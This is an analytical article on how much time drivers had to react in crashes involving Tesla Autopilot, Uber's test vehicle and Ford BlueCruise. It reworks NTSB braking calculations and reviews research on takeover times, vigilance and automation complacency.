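The earliest warning came less than half a second before impact, too late for any driver to use. Whether a driver could have responded in time without a warning depends on how much of the time that the hazard was visible could have been used to react.

Even how long a hazard was in view can be hard to determine. For the Williston crash, NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible for at least 7 seconds, and NTSB estimated up to 10.4 seconds. NHTSA (2018) later presented sight-line measurements made with similar vehicles. In those measurements, a person in the Tesla driver's position began to see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet and could see all of it from 961 feet, or about 13 and 9 seconds away at 74 mph. For part of that time, the truck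 had not yet turned into the Tesla's path.

### The Tempe calculation

NTSB's most detailed analysis of the time available to a driver was for the Uber crash. When the radar first detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was near the end of a curve and about to come out from under an overpass. Based on eye-movement research, NTSB reasoned that drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane while steering through a curve, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed her yet. The curve ended 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 243 feet away. She had just entered the lane next to the car's, where a driver on a straight road would normally be looking.

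The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of her by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of the end of the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. It rounded this to "2 to 4 seconds" for an attentive operator to detect her and begin to respond.

The report does not show the calculation, but the figures look like the time to impact minus the time the car needs to stop. Police braking tests on that road gave an average deceleration of 0.92 g, and a car braking at that rate from 44 mph stops in about 2.1 seconds. Subtracting 2.1 seconds from 5.6 gives 3.5 seconds, and subtracting it from 3.9 gives 1.8 seconds, which is within a tenth of a second of the published figure.

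If that is the method, it understates the time available. A car that brakes steadily to a stop averages half its original speed, so in those 2.1 seconds it covers only half the ground it would have covered without braking. The driver has to start braking when the remaining distance equals the stopping distance, which is:

d = v² / 2a = (19.7 m/s)² / (2 × 9.0 m/s²) ≈ 21 metres, or 70 feet

At 44 mph a car covers 70 feet in 1.1 seconds, so the last moment for braking was about 1.1 seconds before impact. That left 2.8 seconds to respond from the end of the curve and 4.5 seconds from the first detection. These two figures are calculated from NTSB's speed and braking data and are not NTSB findings. They assume that the brakes reach full force at once. Allowing 0.2 seconds for the force to build up, as NTSB did in its report on the Ford crashes, reduces them to 2.6 and 4.3 seconds.

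Volvo's simulation of the crash also suggests that NTSB's cut-off was too early. Automatic braking began only 1.4 seconds before impact, yet in most variations the car missed the pedestrian without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo's collision warning would have sounded 1.4 seconds before the last braking point. A driver looking at a phone when it sounded might have responded in time, but only just.

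The larger uncertainty is what a driver could have seen. In the video from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg appears only about 2 seconds before the collision, starting with her shoes. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same hour and found the visibility considerably better than in the video, so they had good reason to reject the video as a guide to what a driver could see. If a driver had seen no better than the camera, the time available would have been about 0.9 seconds, and even a watchful operator would probably have hit her.

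Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer of similar height to the pedestrian, in dark clothing and holding a bicycle. The driver could see her from 637 feet, a distance the car would cover in nearly 10 seconds at 44 mph. The test is good evidence that the streetlights were bright enough. But the driver was going 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so it is weak evidence of when an unsuspecting driver would have noticed her.

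### San Antonio and Philadelphia

For the Ford crashes, NTSB calculated how long the stationary car was in view but not when the driver had to brake. The table applies both methods. The Ford rows assume braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, somewhat gentler than the 1 g that NTSB considers typically achievable on a dry, level road. The last column is again calculated from NTSB's figures.

| Crash and starting point | Clear view | Left after subtracting the full stopping time | Left after subtracting the travel time over the stopping distance |
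|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, first detection | 5.6 s | 3.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Tempe, end of the curve | 3.9 s | 1.9 s | 2.8 s |
| San Antonio, 74.7 mph | 11.9 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Philadelphia, 71 mph | 5.0 s | 0.8 s | 2.9 s |
| Philadelphia, at the 45 mph limit | 7.9 s | 5.3 s | 6.6 s |

In San Antonio, the driver had more than 7 seconds to start braking by either calculation, so the choice of method hardly matters. The road was straight and lit, and the line of sight to the Honda was 1,300 feet.

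A car ahead could have blocked the Ford driver's view and left less time to respond. The witness who estimated 5 to 15 seconds between her swerve and the crash was driving a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford, and if the Ford had been close behind, her car would have hidden the Honda until she swerved. NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind her, partly because neither driver remembered seeing the other. It also calculated that she could have watched the crash site in her mirror for at least 11 seconds, which makes her longer estimates possible but does not rule out the shorter ones. Even if her shortest estimate is right and her car hid the Honda until she swerved, the Ford driver would have had about 2.8 seconds to start braking.

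In the Philadelphia crash, whether an attentive driver would have had time to respond depends on how the time is calculated. Subtracting the full stopping time leaves 0.8 seconds, which is too little for almost anyone, but the correct subtraction leaves 2.9 seconds. Traveling at 71 mph instead of 45 cut the available time by more than half, because the driver had 2.9 seconds less of clear view and needed to start braking 0.8 seconds earlier.

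These figures assume an empty lane ahead, but a Hyundai Genesis was in it. NTSB could not determine when the Genesis swerved out, because the Ford stored only the last 2 seconds of sensor data before the impact, and the Genesis was already in the centre lane when that data began. The Elantra was therefore in clear view for between 2 and about 5 seconds. If it was visible for only 2 seconds, the Ford was 209 feet away when it came into view and needed about 220 feet to stop, so braking alone would not have prevented the crash.

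NTSB's conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. It found that the Philadelphia driver had "adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and initiate an evasive maneuver", but the supporting analysis refers to an attentive driver travelling at the 45 mph speed limit. The conclusion is easy to accept at that speed, but at 71 mph, behind a car that may have blocked the view, an attentive driver might also have crashed. An attentive driver would probably not have been going that fast, but speeding and inattention are separate faults, and the table shows that speeding alone used up most of the margin.

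A driver who cannot stop in time may still make a crash survivable by braking. NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began emergency braking 146 feet from a stationary vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. It cited an analysis of US crash data in which the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at an impact speed of 74 mph and under 1 percent at 39 mph. In the San Antonio crash, the car was 146 feet away about 1.3 seconds before impact.

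### Why a stopped car is visible before it is recognisable

All these calculations start when the hazard comes into view, but a driver who sees a car ahead at night has no reason to brake until it is clear that the car is not moving. At 1,300 feet, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about a quarter of a degree, half the width of the full Moon. Its lights do not show whether it has stopped, because moving cars have their tail lights on too.

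NTSB identified looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer, as the main cue in San Antonio. This cue comes late because the image of a stationary car doubles in size each time the time to impact halves. For the Ford driver, the Honda's image would have doubled between 12 and 6 seconds before impact, again between 6 and 3 seconds, and again between 3 and 1.5. For the first several seconds, the growth is so gradual that the Honda would have looked much like a car travelling at the Ford's speed.

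Drivers are also slower to recognise hazards they do not expect. Laboratory studies cited by NTSB showed people short clips of road scenes and asked whether there was a hazard. When half the clips contained one, people could detect sudden, obvious hazards after seeing less than half a second of video. When only 1 percent did, people who viewed the clips briefly missed such hazards in 57 percent of trials. Watching clips is much simpler than driving, so the percentages do not carry over to the road, but a stationary car in the centre lane of a nearly empty interstate at 9:48 p.m. is closer to the 1 percent condition.

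The accounts of drivers who avoided the stationary cars give some idea of how late people recognize a stopped car in practice. The Chevrolet driver in San Antonio was steering and controlling her speed herself, at an estimated 65 to 70 mph. At that speed the Honda would have been in her line of sight for about 13 seconds, yet she told investigators that she came upon it suddenly and narrowly missed it. Her lane change was faster than usual, though she said she did not jerk the wheel. She did not recall any lights on the Honda, although the physical evidence suggests that some were on.

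In Philadelphia the Genesis driver swerved around the stopped cars, then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. The police report gave no indication that she was distracted or impaired. Her speed before the swerve is unknown, so how much warning she had is also unknown.

These two drivers are the closest either case has to a comparison group, and they support NTSB's view that the hazards were avoidable. They also suggest that a reasonable driver might not have acted as soon as a hazard came into clear view. The sample is small, and NTSB has no account from anyone else who may have passed the stopped cars earlier.

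### Which response time belongs in the sum

Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond after realising that there is a hazard, and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build up. The driver then has to recognise the hazard by the following times before reaching it:

- **San Antonio:** 3.9 seconds, or about 130 metres. That is 8 seconds after the Honda came into view.
- **Philadelphia at 71 mph:** 3.8 seconds, which is 1.2 seconds after the Elantra came into view if nothing was in the way. At 45 mph it would have been nearly 5 seconds after.
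- **Tempe:** 2.8 seconds, which is 1.1 seconds after the end of the curve, or 2.8 seconds after the first detection.

The San Antonio result would survive almost any reasonable response time. The others would not, so the choice of figure matters.

An attentive driver is already watching the road, so takeover times from experiments, which usually include looking up from another task, are the wrong measure here. The average of 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis would use up nearly all the time available in Philadelphia and, counting from the end of the curve, in Tempe. A takeover time would be the right measure for asking whether a distracted driver could have responded in time to an earlier warning.

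Investigators and expert witnesses more often use perception–brake time, which runs from the appearance of a hazard to the first touch of the brake. Marc Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) gives three typical values. Drivers brake in about 0.7 to 0.75 seconds when they know when and where a signal will come. They take about 1.25 seconds for unexpected but ordinary signals, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds for surprises, such as something entering the road. The averages in Horrey and Wickens's simulator study are similar, at 1.5 and 2 seconds.

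Green's surprise figure suits a pedestrian stepping off a kerb better than it suits a stationary car on a straight road. The stationary car has been in sight all along, so the person reconstructing the crash has to decide when it became a hazard.

Markkula, Engström and colleagues made this criticism in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (2016), using recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in everyday driving. They found that braking depended strongly on how quickly the vehicle ahead was looming. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the looming reached a certain level, and sooner in more urgent situations. Markkula and colleagues concluded that drivers brake fairly quickly in response to looming cues that build up late, rather than reacting slowly to a "hazard onset" chosen by a researcher.

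*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström et al., 2024) extended the idea beyond rear-end conflicts. In its framework, a driver's response starts to build when the scene departs from what the driver expected others to do. Response time is therefore measured from that departure, and when it occurs depends on what the driver had reason to expect. A pedestrian in the next lane, walking steadily towards the car's path, departs from most drivers' expectations well before she is in front of the car. Tail lights far ahead on an interstate don't do so until the gap has visibly closed.

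This approach fits the crashes best, although it does not produce a single number for investigators to subtract. It starts timing the response later and makes the response shorter, and the two changes partly cancel out. In San Antonio, a driver who recognised that the Honda was stationary only 4 seconds before reaching it, and braked within a second, would still have stopped in time. However, both studies are based on ordinary driving, and a driver whose feet have been idle under partial automation may be slower to reach the pedal.

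Applied to the Tesla crashes, the same braking assumption gives very different margins:

- **Williston.** On NHTSA's 7 seconds, the driver had nearly 5 seconds to start braking, assuming the truck was already turning. This is one of the clearer cases.
- **Mountain View.** The driver had about 4 seconds to start braking after Autosteer turned towards the barrier, and twice before he had corrected a similar error within 2.
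- **Culver City.** The car was slow enough that it could have stopped from less than a second away. With the fire truck revealed 3 to 4 seconds before impact, the driver had roughly 2 to 3 seconds.
- **Delray Beach.** At 69 mph the driver had to brake about 2 seconds before impact, and the truck began to cross no more than about 4 seconds before it. That leaves 2 seconds at most, in the dark, to see that the truck was not going to wait.

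The Culver City driver said he was looking forward but could not see the fire truck soon enough to avoid it (Fortune, 2019). Two to 3 seconds is more than Green's figure for responding to a surprise, and the truck's emergency lights were flashing, so an attentive driver would probably have at least begun braking before impact. But the margin is small enough that his lack of response does not by itself disprove his account. The stronger evidence against it is that a witness saw him looking down.

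The conclusion that an attentive driver would have had time to respond is least secure for the Delray Beach crash. NTSB had the car's forward video as well as the security footage. The truck slowed at the stop sign without stopping. An alert driver might have taken this as a reason to ease off before the truck entered the road, but might equally have thought it was about to give way.

The same arithmetic applies to NHTSA's larger review of Autopilot crashes, which separately counted crashes where the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds. At 70 mph, 5 seconds of visibility leaves just under 3 seconds to start braking. That is enough time for an attentive driver who recognises the hazard promptly, with little to spare.

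### The objection of hindsight

Investigators calculate the time available knowing that a collision followed and exactly where the hazard was, whereas the driver faced a road full of things that might matter. It is easy to count 12 seconds of warning once you know that the Honda was stationary, and the police officer in Tempe who spotted a colleague from 637 feet had, in effect, been told what to look for. On this view, investigators are comparing real drivers with an imaginary one who notices the right object at the earliest possible moment, so any real driver will look negligent.

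The objection has some force against figures for clear view, and NTSB has partly allowed for it. In Tempe it gave the lower figure of 1.9 seconds as well as the higher one because a real driver would have been looking through the curve. In San Antonio it said that the sparse traffic and the difficulty of judging whether a car is moving made the Honda hard to recognise. NTSB also qualified its findings. In Tempe it found that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash "or mitigate the impact", and in both Ford crashes it found that the driver could at least have begun an evasive manoeuvre.

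A better reply is that some of the evidence does not depend on hindsight. The Chevrolet driver avoided the Honda without knowing beforehand that it was there, and the Mountain View driver corrected the two earlier steering errors without advance notice. The recordings of where drivers were looking do not depend on hindsight either. The Uber operator was looking down for almost the whole of Herzberg's approach, and the San Antonio driver looked at the navigation screen for 4 of the last 5 seconds before the crash. These two had little or no chance to recognise anything, regardless of what an ideal driver would have recognised, or when.

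The remaining objection is to the comparison itself. These calculations assume a driver who is watching the road at the crucial moment, however long the automation has been working without trouble. NTSB wrote in the Tempe report that research on how well people monitor automation for failures is consistent, and that "humans are very poor at this task". The calculation can therefore support a claim about cause, that attention would probably have prevented a crash, but it can't show how many people in the same seat would have been paying attention after the same 19 minutes of uneventful automated driving. NTSB doesn't have to answer that question, since by law its investigations do not assign fault or legal liability, and its reports are not admissible in civil suits for damages. Courts and manufacturers use the same standard to decide whether the driver is to blame, and for that purpose it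 is harder to leave out how many ordinary people would have failed in the same way.

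## How do drivers respond when failures are rare and no warning comes?

In most takeover experiments, the car tells participants when to act, so the results cannot show how many drivers would still be watching the road after a long, uneventful stretch of automation. A smaller set of experiments resembles the crashes more closely because researchers remove the warning, make the hazard rare, or let the automation run smoothly for half an hour before it fails.

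### Failures with no alert

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds supervise a simulated car that steered itself round a bend at 18 mph. In each 15-second trial, the researchers added a steering error that made the car drift towards the edge of the road without any alert. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take over. Each completed 192 trials, with 28 versions of the failure. The most severe would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds and the mildest in 19.5.

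Participants nearly always coped. The car left the road in only nine trials, about a quarter of 1 percent. How fast they responded depended on how fast the car was drifting. If T is the number of seconds the car would take to leave the road after the failure, the fitted averages were:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 T

response time = T − time left = 0.64 T − 0.33

Drivers responded in about 1.1 seconds when a failure left 2.2 seconds to spare, and in about 4.2 seconds when it left 7.1. They seem to wait until an error is large enough to notice, so a slow drift gives them more time but takes longer to detect.

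In half the trials, participants also listened to spoken letters and counted certain ones. This cut the time left at takeover by about 0.1 seconds, made it roughly 10 percent more variable, and weakened the first steering correction by about 12 percent. These effects were small compared with the ordinary variation. Differences between trials by the same person accounted for 61 percent of the spread in the model's predictions, and differences between people for 35 percent. A driver who catches an error once may well be slower the next time. This is relevant to the Mountain View crash, because Walter Huang had corrected his Tesla's steering twice before it.

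Mole and colleagues call their results a best case. There was no traffic, nothing drew participants' eyes from the road, and they knew the car would go wrong again within seconds. To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a car that stops turning on a bend in two settings. The car leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds on a typical British rural road at 60 mph, and in 2.7 seconds on a motorway at 70 mph. They counted a driver as too late if less than half a second remained before the car left its lane. When they added one second for surprise, based on Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the practice effect, more than 75 percent of the simulated failures ended outside the lane. On the rural road, that left the driver 0.1 seconds to respond, so the result follows almost entirely from the timings. On the motorway it left 1.2 seconds, so the result depends more on the model.

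Drivers find silent failures harder to catch when they have something else to look at. In 2019, *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, by Louw, Kuo and colleagues, examined simulator drivers who had a visual task unrelated to driving (an "NDRT") when the automation failed. According to a summary by Mole and colleagues, drivers with a task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. Responses were also slower and more variable on straight roads than on bends, where the car drifts off course faster. A visual alert did appear, so the failures were not completely silent, but a driver looking elsewhere would not have seen it.

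Both experiments concern steering, whereas most of the crashes involved a car that failed to slow down. Mole and colleagues describe earlier work by Piccinini's team on adaptive cruise control that stopped working without warning. Drivers took longer to brake than when driving manually, and longer still when the situation was less urgent. Piccinini's team could reproduce this with a model of manual braking by assuming either that drivers under automation build up evidence of a hazard more slowly, or that they disregard some of the looming (the growth of the car ahead in their view) because they expect the automation to deal with it. The difference matters for the crashes because, under the second explanation, a driver could watch a stopped car grow larger and not yet treat it as a problem.

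Safe-D (2021), a transport research centre led from Virginia Tech, also ran a simulator experiment on silent failures and combined it with recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. Its models based on looming fitted drivers' responses better than models that assume a fixed reaction time. In the recordings, drivers' decisions also depended heavily on how far their last glance was from the road.

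### Looking at the obstacle and not acting

A test-track study by Volvo researchers resembles the crashes more closely than any of these, because most participants met only one obstacle, after 30 minutes of faultless automation. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car around a rural test track at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), while special software kept it precisely in its lane. Then the car ahead swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the participant about 3 seconds from the obstacle.

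The researchers ran three experiments, adding instruction and reminders each time.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Preparation | Brief instruction to supervise the car | Two-page manual on the driver's duty and the car's limits | 30 minutes of training, including a video of an obstacle the car does not detect |
| Reminders | None | To look at the road | To look at the road and, for half the group, to hold the wheel |
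| Object | Inflatable car | Garbage bag | Either |
| Did the car brake by itself? | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | 6 steered, only 1 of them before the car braked | 5 hit the bag | 16 hit the object |

In experiment 1, participants got no reminders, and many stopped supervising the car. More than a third looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at a time, and the longest of these glances lasted 39.6 seconds. One participant was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. All this happened within half an hour, even though two test leaders were in the car and phones were forbidden.

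The reminders largely solved that problem. Nobody in experiment 2 looked away for more than 8 seconds. Yet 21 of the 76 participants (28 percent) in experiments 2 and 3 hit the object. All five who hit the bag in experiment 2 had been looking ahead throughout the last 5 seconds.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no measurable difference to whether they hit the object. In experiment 3, nine of the 30 people who had to hold the wheel hit the object, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel. The groups are small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the result adds to the doubts about hands-on detection in the Tesla crashes.

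The published abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes all 21 as crashing "with their eyes on the conflict object". Looking away still mattered in experiment 3, where 38 percent of those who crashed looked away at least once in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. Across the two experiments, about 15 of the 76 participants, or one in five, hit the object without looking away in those 5 seconds.

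Drivers who were looking ahead did not always notice the object. It had been briefly visible on a bend 14 seconds earlier. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed it before the car ahead swerved, although the video showed them facing it while it was in view.

In interviews afterwards, participants most often said that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it was not going to act. One said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average and the others at 3.8. The researchers conclude that a driver must see the obstacle and also predict that the car will not avoid it. However, they collected the ratings after the event, and drivers who had just failed to brake may have reported more trust to explain why.

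An earlier failure did not put participants on their guard. Fifteen minutes into experiment 2, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane, and six of the 16 participants did not stop it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Either the drift had not taught them that the car might also fail to avoid an object, or 15 minutes of good driving had restored their confidence in it.

The participants knew the test track was safe, which may have affected how they responded. Some said that the test was controlled and that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag said they had chosen not to intervene. A driver facing a real fire truck would have a much stronger reason to brake. Victor and colleagues accept that they cannot tell how many drivers would behave the same way in traffic.

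The study also did not compare participants with people driving the same route themselves. A car at 70 km/h stops in about 25 metres if it brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, as in the earlier calculations, so participants had roughly 1.7 seconds after the object came into full view to start braking, and somewhat longer to swerve. That is close to the 1.5 seconds Green gives for responding to a surprise, and some manual drivers might have hit the object too. The 28 percent collision rate therefore reflects both the effect of automation and the difficulty of the task. Still, 55 of the 76 participants avoided the object, so the time was enough for most people.

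The set-up closely resembles the Culver City crash, in which the driver said he never saw the fire truck. His claim is at least possible, because so many participants faced the object without registering it, although a witness thought he was looking down.

### Hazards missed as a drive goes on

Victor's participants could choose to stop paying attention. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) studied people who kept trying to. Their participants monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and looked for hazards it could not detect. People detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and the researchers expected to find it in this task.

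*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study in which 22 young adults passed cars waiting at junctions and pressed a button whenever one had stopped in a dangerous position. At the end of the drive, they detected 30 percent fewer of the dangerous cars than at the beginning and responded more slowly. They also described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

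The same three researchers later ran 60 licensed drivers through a similar 40-minute drive, though the task differed from motorway driving. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph in fog. A waiting car appeared every 2 or 4 seconds and stayed in view for a third of a second. About 5 percent of these cars were dangerous, with the front sticking out 38 centimetres into the lane, so participants had to detect one every 38 or 75 seconds on average. Detection fell mainly between the first 10 minutes and the second, then levelled off.

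Part of that decline may reflect greater caution about pressing the button. Participants pressed it less often for safe cars too as the drive went on, perhaps because they were adjusting to fewer hazards than in the practice session. But they also became worse at telling safe cars from dangerous ones, which a change in caution can't explain.

The vigilance decrement has two competing explanations. Monitoring may be so dull that the mind wanders, or so demanding that people run out of attention. Greenlee's team favours the second, because the 60 drivers did worse when cars came more often or in unpredictable places. If monitoring had been merely dull, a busier task should have helped. The case for overload is incomplete, because the predicted faster decline in performance on a busier task was not statistically significant. The overload explanation may also not apply to an almost empty interstate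 at night, where there is little to inspect.

The timing fits some of the crashes better than others. Autopilot or Uber's system had been on for 14 to 19 minutes in Culver City, Mountain View and Tempe, long enough for detection to have fallen in Greenlee's simulator. In Delray Beach, Autopilot had been on for less than 10 seconds. The researchers also took away the 60 drivers' phones and watches before they started, whereas in several of the crashes a screen was the main suspected cause of the driver's inattention. The vigilance decrement is a decline over time in drivers who are trying to pay attention, so it would have added to any distraction from a screen.

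### The laboratory studies behind NTSB's analysis

In its report on the Ford crashes, NTSB relied on three studies of how people detect hazards, two of which are the experiments with short clips of road scenes. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) put a hazard in half the clips and adjusted the clips' length until participants were right 80 percent of the time. Younger people needed about 0.25 seconds of video, and older people about 0.45 seconds.

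Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed a hazard only 1 percent of the time, and participants missed 57 percent of the hazards. The two studies measured different things, since Wolfe's team fixed accuracy in advance and measured time, but both results fit the idea that expectation affects what people see in a glance.

NTSB used this research to argue that the San Antonio driver's final look at the road, 0.2 seconds long, was too short to detect the Honda. The argument holds even by the easier standard. His two earlier looks lasted 0.4 seconds each, about as long as the older group needed. Under Wolfe's conditions they might have been enough for a sudden, obvious hazard, but the Honda was neither sudden nor obvious.

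The third is the simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which drivers responded more slowly after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds. None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks away was clearly longer than that, and the experiment gives no direct estimate for someone who looks back and forth every second or so.

None of the three tested a takeover from automation, so their results may not apply unchanged. In a study that simulated automated driving by projecting road scenes in front of a parked car, the time participants had spent looking at another task did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly they pressed a button. This contradicts Horrey and Wickens on the effect of longer looks away, though pressing a button is simpler than avoiding a collision.

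### Complacency as an explanation

NTSB attributed the San Antonio driver's disengagement to "overreliance on and complacency with the vehicle's automation". The agency defines overreliance as using an automated system without monitoring it properly, or in situations it was not designed for. Complacency is an older term from aviation, and researchers have argued for decades about whether the concept explains anything.

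The best-known experiment is by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). Volunteers did a computer task modelled on a pilot's work. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. People whose automation was equally reliable throughout missed far more of its failures than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. The problem disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task.

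Drawing on this and later work, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency is a way of dividing attention, in which people with several tasks pay less attention to the one that seems to work without supervision. They reported that it affects experts as well as beginners and that practice does not remove it. Victor's results are consistent with this, since half an hour of training on the car's limits did not prevent collisions. A review that Victor and colleagues cite is also consistent with it. In the review's 18 studies, from aviation, process control and similar fields, more automation improved routine work but made people worse at recovering when something went wrong.

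On this account, complacency differs from the vigilance decrement. Greenlee's drivers got worse at monitoring even though it was their only task. The San Antonio driver had a competing task, finding a charging station on the navigation screen, and this is the condition in which Parasuraman's volunteers missed failures.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove poor monitoring. Because nobody can look at everything at once, a person who checks each instrument exactly as often as its past reliability justifies will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To call that person complacent rather than unlucky, a researcher would have to show that they checked less often than an ideal observer would have, and few experiments had measured this.

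Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized the concept of complacency for a different reason. They regarded it as a folk model, a familiar label that replaces one description with another and is too vague to be proved wrong. If investigators infer complacency from a driver's lack of monitoring, they cannot then use complacency to explain it.

NTSB's reasoning about the San Antonio crash comes close to being circular in this way. Its evidence that the driver was complacent was his short looks at the road, the earlier alerts and his understanding of how BlueCruise worked. The short looks and the alerts are the behaviour that complacency is supposed to explain. His understanding of BlueCruise gave him reason to know better, but it doesn't explain why he looked away.

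Defenders of the concept of complacency reply that researchers can measure monitoring separately from its consequences. They can use eye movements or requests for data to count how often people check the information they need, and compare that with how often the task requires a check. Complacency then makes the testable prediction that people check less as the automation becomes more dependable and miss more of its failures as a result. This answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection for laboratory studies. It also answers much of Moray and Inagaki's, provided that the researcher can say how much checking is enough.

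Drivers using Level 2 systems must watch at all times, which gives a rough standard for judging their attention. A gaze record can show whether a driver met that standard, as it did in San Antonio. There is no gaze record for the Delray Beach driver, so NTSB inferred his inattention mainly from the collision, which is the inference Moray and Inagaki warned against.

Even a good gaze record cannot show whether automation caused the driver to look away. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study of Tesla users, quotes one owner who said he had travelled 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Another said he was comfortable taking his eyes off the road for 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email, but that he had always done this and used to read a whole newspaper on his phone in a Honda Civic, so what looks like complacency may be an older habit. Showing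 that automation changed a driver's habits requires a record of the same person, or a similar one, driving without it. The crash investigations contain almost no such records.

### How much of the gap these experiments reproduce

Removing the warning accounts for little of the gap by itself, and the rarity of failures and drivers' trust in the car probably matter more. Mole's participants had no alert and still kept the car on the road in more than 99 percent of trials, because they expected a failure every 15 seconds. Victor's participants expected nothing in particular, and more than a quarter hit the object. The tasks are too different for that comparison to measure the effect of expectation, but it is consistent with the clip studies and with the finding that drivers respond about a second faster if they have taken over before.

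Half an hour on a test track was therefore enough for ordinary employees to show most of what investigators found in the crashes: long looks away, sleep, and collisions without any attempt to brake or steer. The experiment does not show how common these are on the road. Even if the 76 participants were a random sample of drivers, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent.

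Experimenters also have to stage the hazard. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one severe or fatal car crash per 39 million kilometres driven. Their participants each covered about 35 kilometres, so at that rate one such crash would occur in more than a million drives of that length. Situations that need a quick response are much more common, but still far too rare to wait for in a laboratory.

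An hour-long session cannot reproduce months of use. The San Antonio driver's car had covered almost 12,000 miles, or about 200 hours at 60 mph, though not all of it with BlueCruise on. Uber's operator had driven the same loop 73 times. If trust grows with each uneventful trip, a 30-minute session understates the problem. But drivers can also learn over time where the system fails, as Huang had with the gore in Mountain View. Studies that follow the same drivers over months could show which effect is stronger.

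Participants in an experiment also do not choose their distractions, because researchers assign them a task or forbid phones, and then watch them. Huang was alone in his car when he chose to open his game, as was Uber's operator when she put her phone in the console. Experiments can measure how fast people recover from a distraction, but researchers need recordings of everyday driving to learn how often people choose one when alone on a dull road.

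## How can short average times fit with drivers who never respond?

An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is compatible with some drivers hitting a stopped car without braking. The average gives little information about the slowest participants in an experiment, and researchers often leave out participants who never respond. Crash files, by contrast, usually leave out drivers who respond well, because those drivers avoid crashing.

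### The slow tail

Drivers need at least a few tenths of a second to respond to a takeover request, but there is no upper limit on how long they can take. Takeover times therefore tend to cluster at the short end, with a few very slow responses that pull the mean above the median, the time by which half the drivers have responded. From 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the mean is about 12 percent above the median.

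DinparastDjadid, Lee and colleagues studied the slowest takeovers in *Designing for the Extremes*. Their 76 participants sat in a real car cab inside a moving simulator at the University of Iowa and answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. A repeating tone and a dashboard icon then signaled them to take over. Depending on the group, the signal came 3, 6 or 9 seconds before the hazard. The hazards included a pedestrian in a work zone, a slow vehicle ahead and a stopped car that came into view late.

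The researchers used quantile regression, which estimates how a condition changes a chosen percentile of response times instead of the mean. They chose the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles (85 percent of responses are faster than the 85th percentile). The effect of a longer time budget or a different hazard was usually largest at the 85th percentile, so conditions that slowed the typical driver usually slowed those who were slow to respond by more.

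The stopped car that appeared late, the event most like the Culver City crash, produced the slowest responses. Drivers took 2.34 seconds on average, but the 85th percentile was 3.72 seconds. Across all conditions, the mean and the 85th percentile differed by 0.14 to 1.76 seconds. The researchers caution that a simulator may exaggerate slow responses because crashing in one has no real consequences.

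Even the 85th percentile leaves out the slowest 15 of every 100 responses, and crashes may involve much slower responses than that. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the takeover time of a driver asleep at the wheel might lie beyond the 99.999th percentile, a range that holds one response in 100,000. The Iowa analysis had 648 responses, so it was unlikely to include one that rare. To make very slow responses easier to study, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to publish every individual takeover time as well as the mean and standard deviation.

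An average takeover time cannot be a safe minimum when a large share of drivers take longer. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* nonetheless describes the 2.72-second average as roughly the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely.

### Participants with no takeover time

A participant who hits the obstacle without touching the controls has no takeover time to include in the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that the time budget therefore limits the takeover times an experiment can record. If the collision comes 5 seconds after the request, no takeover time can exceed 5 seconds.

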